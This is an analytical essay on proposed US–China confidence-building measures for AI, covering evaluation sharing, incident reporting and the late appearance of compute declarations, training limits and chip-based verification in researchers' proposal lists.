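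Two governments can also use the same word for tests that measure different things. Siddiqui and colleagues found only moderate overlap between American and Chinese documents on evaluations. Biden's executive order addressed how much AI adds to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet. A benchmark from the CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank, classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refused direct questions about nerve gas might pass a test for illegal content and still help a chemist with the individual steps of making it. The documents date from 2024 or earlier, and Siddiqui and colleagues already saw the two approaches converging.

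Red-teaming varies even more from list to list. Only Shoker and colleagues proposed that people from rival countries attack the same model together. Puscas proposed only table-top exercises. In the four lists that merely mention red-teaming, the term covers anything from an exchange of methods to a contest to defeat verification equipment.

The 2023 workshop's provenance measures were meant to help a government decide during a crisis whether a video is genuine. The documents that Siddiqui and colleagues compared have broader aims. Chinese draft laws would require AI providers to add hidden identifiers to content to make it traceable. Biden's order called for "software bills of materials", which list the components of a piece of software, including any AI models in it. Such a list could help a company find a faulty component, but not recognize a fake speech.

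### Sharing, reporting and responding

The meaning of "incident" changed between the first two lists. For Horowitz and Scharre, an incident was an encounter between military forces, as in the 1972 naval agreement. Shoker and colleagues cite that proposal in their section on incident sharing, but then suggest a database of incidents from which developers could learn. Their military example is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors and happened partly because the crew misunderstood new touchscreen controls. A navy can learn from such an accident even if no rival was involved.

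The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities that people often confuse. The forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The last row of the table shows which scored lists come closest to each activity.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
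|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, by a deadline | During the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Varies |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and recovery |
| Closest lists | Shoker and colleagues; Scher and colleagues | IFP; Manchester Compact | Horowitz and Scharre |

Puscas mentions an "incident reporting mechanism or database" in a single phrase, although a database for learning from incidents and a duty to report them need different rules. The forum thinks near misses should be shared voluntarily, because a broad duty to report them would make serious cases harder to notice. It also warns that companies will share less if what they say in confidence can trigger a legal duty to report. A government also needs staff to act on the reports it receives.

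The forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow, but the distinction is still useful. In March 2025 members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and they may use what they receive only for safety and security. The forum reports "concrete" first-year improvements but gives no examples. All six members are American companies, so their experience shows at most that commercial competitors can share such information, not that rival states can.

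The US–China channel doesn't fit any of the three columns well. A specific event would trigger an alert, as with incident reporting. But reporting usually works because a law obliges a company to tell an authority, and no one has authority over the United States and China, so either government can decide not to send an alert. The same is true of the urgent contact that MacCarthy and Schonander suggest. "Notification" is probably the best word for both, and it leaves open whether the two governments would then work together to contain the problem.

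IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* separates notification from routine information sharing. It proposes four functions for a US–China dialogue: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting up notification procedures, and reviewing incidents afterwards. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* instead proposes one channel for both notification and information sharing. Officials would use a single channel regularly, so they would know it worked before an emergency, but routine messages could also make an urgent one easier to miss.

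### Are the lists independent?

Agreement among the nine lists would be stronger evidence if nine groups had reached it separately, but the first three clearly did not. Shoker and colleagues cite Horowitz and Scharre's report, two articles that Horowitz co-wrote, and Puscas's 2022 framing paper. Two of the 2023 authors worked at CNAS, which had published the 2021 list. Two more worked at the same Georgetown center as Helen Toner, who had reviewed the 2021 report. Toner had also discussed the subject with Horowitz and UNIDIR's Kerstin Vignard at CNAS that March. Horowitz and Scharre cite a UNIDIR study that Vignard wrote with Giacomo Persi Paoli and others. Persi Paoli later advised Puscas on the 2024 paper and reviewed it.

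These authors also started from similar ideas of what a confidence-building measure (CBM) is. In 2020, Horowitz and colleagues described CBMs as "information-sharing and transparency-enhancing arrangements". Anyone who starts from that description will mostly think of information measures.

The three lists do differ, though. The 2023 workshop left out limits on use, which were prominent in 2021, and Puscas left out provenance, which was prominent in 2023. Treating the three lists as one roughly corrects for their overlap and leaves seven sources. Six of them propose evaluation sharing, five incident sharing and four transparency documents. Red-teaming drops from two sources to one, level with compute declarations and training limits, because both proposals for it came from the small community behind these three lists.

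Siddiqui and colleagues provide better evidence of independent support for evaluations and watermarks, because they excluded think-tank reports and international declarations and read what governments and companies had written for domestic audiences. But a white paper from the Chinese company Tencent refers to American model evaluations, so some of the similarity may come from Chinese companies reading American work.

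MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings proposal openly builds on other people's work. It adopts Sheehan's idea of parallel action and two other researchers' view that the talks should cover shared risks and best practices. The Carnegie Endowment (July 2026), where Sheehan works, also recommended "limited and strategic sharing" of emerging threats and of ways to detect dangerous capabilities. Because the Brookings proposal already draws on Sheehan, Carnegie's recommendation shouldn't be counted as separate support for it.

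American and Chinese authors probably agree partly because they have talked to each other. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes years of unofficial dialogues on subjects from terminology to confidence-building measures. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the measures are good than independent agreement would be. But it may be more useful to diplomats, since experts on both sides have already heard each other's objections.

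The most convincing agreement is among authors with different goals. Scher and colleagues want to stop the most advanced AI development, IFP wants to extend the American lead, and MacCarthy and Schonander want modest talks that require no concessions, but all of them propose some sharing of tests or results. Governments can also support the same measure for opposite reasons. Puscas found that some states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons back CBMs only if they don't replace a treaty, while others consider CBMs enough on their own.

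### Convergence in law

Frameworks for regulating AI companies also have measures in common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine: six bills from US states, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models, and reduce those risks.

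CSIS doubts that the frameworks developed independently. It attributes their similarity to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in several processes at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a California bill, SB 1047, and soon after the governor vetoed the bill, he helped to lead work on the EU code. Some of the civil society groups also shared funders.

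GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, is more confident. It finds that the United States, China, the EU, South Korea and others are converging on four elements, which it describes as "emerging independently":

- a list of extreme risks, namely cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control
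- a compute threshold of about 10²⁶ operations for the most advanced models
- tests before release
- reports of serious incidents

The word "independently" is doubtful, at least for the threshold. CSIS traces the figure of 10²⁶ in most of the state bills to Biden's executive order. The order was also a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, although they settled on 10²⁵. South Korea and China may have chosen a figure near 10²⁶ for their own reasons, but the American precedent is a simpler explanation.

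The agreement on incidents is also loose. Lawmakers in New York, California and the EU agree that companies should report incidents, but not on which ones or how soon. GCSP suggests a standard deadline of about 72 hours, which is New York's rule. According to CSIS, California usually allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code has four deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for lesser harms.

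Testing and incident reporting are therefore common both in law and on the CBM lists, though rival governments don't receive the results under domestic laws. The similarity between countries' laws could still help, because two governments that already collect similar information would find it easier to exchange that information. This also applies to compute, which legislators often use to decide which models a law covers. Developers therefore have to track it, even though few CBM lists ask countries to declare it.

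Stricter measures have done worse in both settings. Lawmakers in California and New York considered mandatory outside evaluations and then dropped them, though Illinois kept them. A requirement that developers be able to shut down their models disappeared after SB 1047. CSIS calls the surviving measures the "minimum common denominator" that the parties would accept, so recurrence is better evidence that a measure is acceptable than that it works. Agreeing to a measure also doesn't guarantee that companies will carry it out. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

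## Why compute and verification measures were missing before 2024

None of the early lists, including the 2023 workshop's, proposed that states declare their compute or limit the training of models. Some did include other kinds of limits and verification. Horowitz and Scharre proposed three limits on military uses of AI in 2021, and the 2023 list by Wehsener and colleagues included inspections, though only in the most demanding version of an agreement on testing.

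Even the narrower claim rests on very few documents. Only two of the nine scored lists date from before 2024, and only one of the seven later lists proposes compute declarations. If every list had a one-in-seven chance of proposing them, two lists would both leave them out about 73% of the time. For verification, which three of the seven later lists propose, the same calculation gives about a third. The early omissions could therefore be due to chance, but they are still worth explaining because several people who wrote the early lists also wrote about compute elsewhere.

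The papers give few reasons for leaving these measures out. Horowitz and Scharre said that arms control was outside their scope. The workshop's participants thought states would resist limits and intrusive monitoring, and doubted that hardware controls would be enough to prevent misuse. Neither list gives a reason for omitting compute declarations. The other explanations below are inferences from dates, author lists and citations.

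### Did the authors see these measures as arms control?

In their list for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) called arms control for military AI a valuable topic to explore. Scharre and his CNAS colleague Megan Lamberth took up the topic in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), where they considered four ways to deal with the difficulty of verifying an agreement on military AI. States could inspect each other's software, limit physical features such as the size of a drone, regulate behavior that outsiders can see, or restrict compute. Restricting compute might mean controlling specialized AI chips or large concentrations of computing hardware.

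Within two years of the first list, one of its authors had written about restricting compute and classed it as arms control. The other, Horowitz, commented on the draft. In 2020, Horowitz and colleagues had also treated CBMs as ways of sharing information, which leaves little room for limits. This is fairly good evidence that training limits were missing from the 2021 list because its authors did not class them as CBMs.

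But the categories were loose, and an author could evidently call similar measures both arms control and confidence-building. Scharre and Lamberth suggest regulating visible behavior through rules for how autonomous ships should act near other ships. These rules are very close to the autonomous incidents agreement, which Scharre had helped to propose as a CBM. The CNAS list also adopts Marie-France Desjardins' division of CBMs into four areas, two of which are inspections and limits on military operations.

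The explanation also doesn't fit compute declarations well, because they restrict nothing and resemble the exchanges of military information in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' repository of confidence-building measures.

### Could anyone have checked?

Inspections would have been very difficult in 2021. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even if inspectors could read a weapon's software, a government could change it as soon as they left, much faster than it could build new missiles.

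Checking hardware was not much easier. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways AI developers could prove claims about their own work. One was the secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor that protects programs and data from the rest of the computer. In one demonstration, using an enclave slowed the training of a small image model only slightly, from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes for each pass through the data. But enclaves were available only on general-purpose chips, and developers of the largest models were moving to specialized ones.

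Developers also had no standard way of reporting compute, partly because operations on less precise numbers need less hardware. Brundage and colleagues weren't sure that anyone could standardize the figures.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) surveyed how governments could use compute to oversee AI, and still described using chips to enforce rules as "highly speculative". The state of the technology therefore helps explain why early authors did not propose a verified limit on training.

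However, some useful checks needed no special chips. Sastry and colleagues note that cloud companies already know how much compute each customer uses, because they often charge by the chip-hour. The traffic in and out of a data center could also help an observer tell whether its computers are training a model or answering customers' questions, without seeing anybody's code. Computers that answer questions need a constant internet connection, while those that train a model usually read data stored on site.

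The early lists include many measures that nobody could check. The CNAS list includes common testing standards because they could still encourage responsible behavior, even though it calls them "not enforceable or verifiable." The workshop recommended system cards while admitting that outsiders would struggle to confirm what the cards said. It would have been odd for lists that accepted unverified reports on a model's abilities to reject chip counts for being unverified.

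Weak verification is a good reason to leave out training limits, because a country that kept to one could fall behind a rival that cheated. Declarations don't create the same risk, so weak verification is a poor reason to leave them out.

### Would governments have agreed?

This explanation has the most support in the papers themselves. Scharre and Lamberth add a general reason to the workshop's doubts about monitoring by arguing that information that would reassure a rival may also show it where one's forces are weak. Sastry and colleagues warn, for example, that a regulator who collected compute figures would be an attractive target for foreign spies, and that governments may be particularly sensitive about military data centers.

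CBMs are also voluntary, so an author who wants governments to adopt a list has a reason to leave out whatever they will refuse.

But the early authors did not follow that rule strictly. Horowitz and Scharre included off-limits areas for autonomous systems even though they expected territorial disputes to be an obstacle. Shoker and colleagues wrote that their measures were not "equally feasible in today's international climate", and they recommended hotlines a few months after China had refused a call from the Pentagon. Both groups could have included compute declarations as a useful measure that was unlikely to be adopted soon.

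Government reluctance also does little to explain why researchers later started proposing compute declarations, training limits and checks between governments. The official lists of late 2026 still contain none of these measures. If governments are about as reluctant as before, something else must have prompted the researchers. Reluctance better explains why the measures are missing from the official lists, and perhaps from the UN's 2024 list, whose author had to keep delegates from every region in mind.

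### Did companies favor what they already did?

OpenAI co-hosted the 2023 workshop, and ten of the 23 named authors worked for AI companies. Companies were already taking, or had promised to take, many of the measures the workshop proposed. Shoker and colleagues write that commercial laboratories are often willing to publish their safety research on evaluations and provenance. They add that watermarks featured prominently in promises AI companies had recently made to the White House, and that developers were already working on some of the measures to protect consumers.

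According to Sastry and colleagues, leading laboratories increasingly withheld the amount of compute behind their main models. They contrast OpenAI's GPT-4 with the earlier GPT-2. Only a few people inside a laboratory may know some of the details that regulators would want. Cloud companies also often say little about the location and capacity of their large data centers. A list that called for compute declarations would have asked the host and several participants to reveal commercially valuable information.

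This evidence is all circumstantial, since nothing in the proceedings suggests that any company objected to a compute measure. The explanation also can't account for the lack of compute declarations in the 2021 list, which two researchers wrote for a think tank, or in the UN's 2024 list.

OpenAI's staff did write about compute elsewhere. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2024, only six months after the workshop's list, had 19 authors. Five of them worked at OpenAI, including the first author, Girish Sastry. The workshop's list also had five OpenAI authors. Neither document represents the views of its authors' employers, but OpenAI clearly did not forbid its staff to discuss chip registries. It may have been more comfortable with the idea in a long research paper than in a list of practical steps from a workshop it had hosted. That would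 be mild company influence, but nothing in either document confirms it.

### Did the ideas belong to a separate literature?

If the people who wrote CBM lists had simply never come across ideas about governing compute, the omission would be easy to understand. The author lists rule this out for at least some of them:

| Author | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, 2020 | CBM list | *Computing Power*, 2024 |
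|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Yes | 2023 workshop | Yes |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Yes | 2023 workshop | Yes |
| Sarah Shoker | No | 2023 workshop | Yes |
| Robert Trager | No | 2023 workshop | Yes |
| Andrew Lohn | Yes | 2023 workshop | No |
| Paul Scharre | Yes | CNAS, 2021 | No |

Four of the workshop's authors, including Shoker, the lead author of its list, later co-wrote the main survey of compute governance. In the month the list came out, Trager proposed that states explore a registry of AI hardware.

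The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, mostly for AI developers. Two of them, red-team exercises and the sharing of AI incidents, are also on the workshop's later list, but the recommendations on hardware security and measuring compute are not.

The compute recommendation was that at least one laboratory should estimate in great detail how much computing power a single project had used. Better figures would help outside auditors find undisclosed work, for instance if they noticed that a company owned much more computing power than its reported project had needed. A government could compare a rival's declared chips with its declared training runs in the same way.

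In an appendix on arms control, Brundage and colleagues went further and called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle", because a chip can perform a known maximum number of operations per second and manufacturers have to make it from materials that people can count, track and inspect. Code and trained models, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy. The group described these ideas as exploratory and did not know what hardware-based verification would look like. Their example was a bottleneck in the manufacture of autonomous weapons, which has little to do with large training runs.

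The overlap is limited evidence because the 2020 report has 59 authors, and being listed implied agreement with the whole report only for the five lead authors. Scharre, Lohn or O'Keefe may not have contributed to the appendix. But Brundage was a lead author in 2020, took part in the 2023 workshop, and was one of the main authors of the 2024 survey, so at least one person at the workshop certainly knew the case for governing compute.

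The workshop's citations suggest that the two subjects stayed separate anyway. Shoker and colleagues cite a great deal of work on arms control, military crises and AI safety, but not Shavit's design for checking training runs, which had come out five months earlier. They cite the report by Wehsener and colleagues for the idea that rivals could develop testing methods together, but don't use what it says about compute.

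The most likely explanation is that the same people put different ideas in different kinds of document. CBM lists drew on Cold War diplomacy and AI companies' existing safety practices, while ideas about compute went into papers on arms control, regulation and technical research. Scharre's two CNAS papers are the clearest example. No author says this, but it fits the author lists and citations better than ignorance or company pressure does.

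### What the 2024 survey proposed between countries

Sastry and colleagues did not recommend particular policies, and they disagreed among themselves about which of their ideas, if any, were desirable. Several of the ideas were international:

- **A chip registry.** Companies that make or sell advanced AI chips would report every transfer, as in Shavit's directory of chip owners, so that auditors could look for missing chips.
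- **Monitoring of what chips are doing.** Developers could keep secure logs for inspectors, an idea that the survey takes from Shavit.
- **A shared reserve of chips.** A group of governments would buy most or all of the newest chips at market prices and release them at a rate they thought safe. They might review the evidence every six months and, if AI was advancing too fast, deliver only half of the chips that customers had ordered.
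- **Joint control of risky training runs.** Chips would start a very large run only after several parties had approved it with digital signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.
- **A joint research project.** Rival countries could build a large computing cluster together, on the model of the European physics laboratory CERN, and increase their contributions step by step. The more each country put in, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of the same size.

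The registry would contain much the same information as a compute declaration. The reserve comes closest to a limit on training, though it would slow the supply of chips instead of capping any single run. Sastry and colleagues say that joint control may be justified only in extreme cases. A veto over training runs would also give its holder a great deal of power.

The argument for monitoring is a traditional confidence-building one. If a country invests heavily in compute and its rivals don't know why, they may become afraid and invest more themselves. The comparison is with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American overestimates of the Soviet missile force created political pressure for a larger American one. Sastry and colleagues add that more openness could sometimes make a race worse, for example because a country that learned it was only slightly behind might decide to speed up.

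Shoker and Trager could have made the same argument in the workshop's list six months earlier, but they made it in a survey of compute governance. This is further evidence that the two kinds of document had different conventions.

### What changed after 2023

The lists changed less than the later proposals suggest, and largely because different people began writing them. Most of the new interest came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Institute for Progress (IFP), which had written none of the earlier lists. The UN's 2024 list and the 2026 Brookings proposal continue the older tradition of modest steps between governments and still leave out compute.

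Three developments might have encouraged them:

| Development | Main dates | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compute thresholds | Biden's order, October 2023; revoked January 2025 | *Promising Topics* suggests thresholds for unofficial talks, 2025 |
| Research on verification | Shavit, March 2023; the MIRI survey of methods, 2024; the RAND paper, 2025 | MIRI's draft treaty proposes declarations, training limits and inspections, 2025 |
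| Concern about automated AI research | Employees' letter, July 2026 | IFP recommends a large program of verification research, 2026 |

Legal thresholds came at about the right time to explain why compute measures began to appear, but the UN list, published nine months after Biden's order, didn't include them. The order gave governments a number to discuss, which probably helped make thresholds one of the subjects *Promising Topics* lists for unofficial talks. But MIRI published its treaty after Trump had revoked the order, and the treaty's ceiling is a hundredth of the order's threshold.

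If concern about automated AI research began with the employees' letter, it came too late to explain the 2025 treaty. It explains the IFP paper very well, since IFP was responding to the letter.

Progress in verification research is the explanation that best fits the timing. The treaty came a year after the MIRI survey, and Aaron Scher was a lead author of both. By then, supporters of a training limit could cite a range of methods for checking compliance, which Horowitz and Scharre could not have done in 2021.

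Opinion about compute had also changed. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues noted that experts disagreed about how much computing power mattered to progress in AI. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, Scharre and Lamberth were unsure whether large training runs were worth their cost or how long the trend towards them could continue. By 2024, Sastry and colleagues treated compute as central to the most advanced models. Such earlier doubts may help to explain why the 2021 list ignored compute. They can't explain the workshop's list, because Shoker and colleagues attributed the improvement in foundation models partly to computing power.

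The timing alone doesn't show that verification research caused the change. MIRI's researchers wanted to prevent superintelligence, and they may have studied verification because they already had a treaty in mind. In that case, fear of what advanced AI might do led to both the research and the proposals, and the research explains only why the treaty could be so detailed. That fear was already public in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause in advanced AI development.
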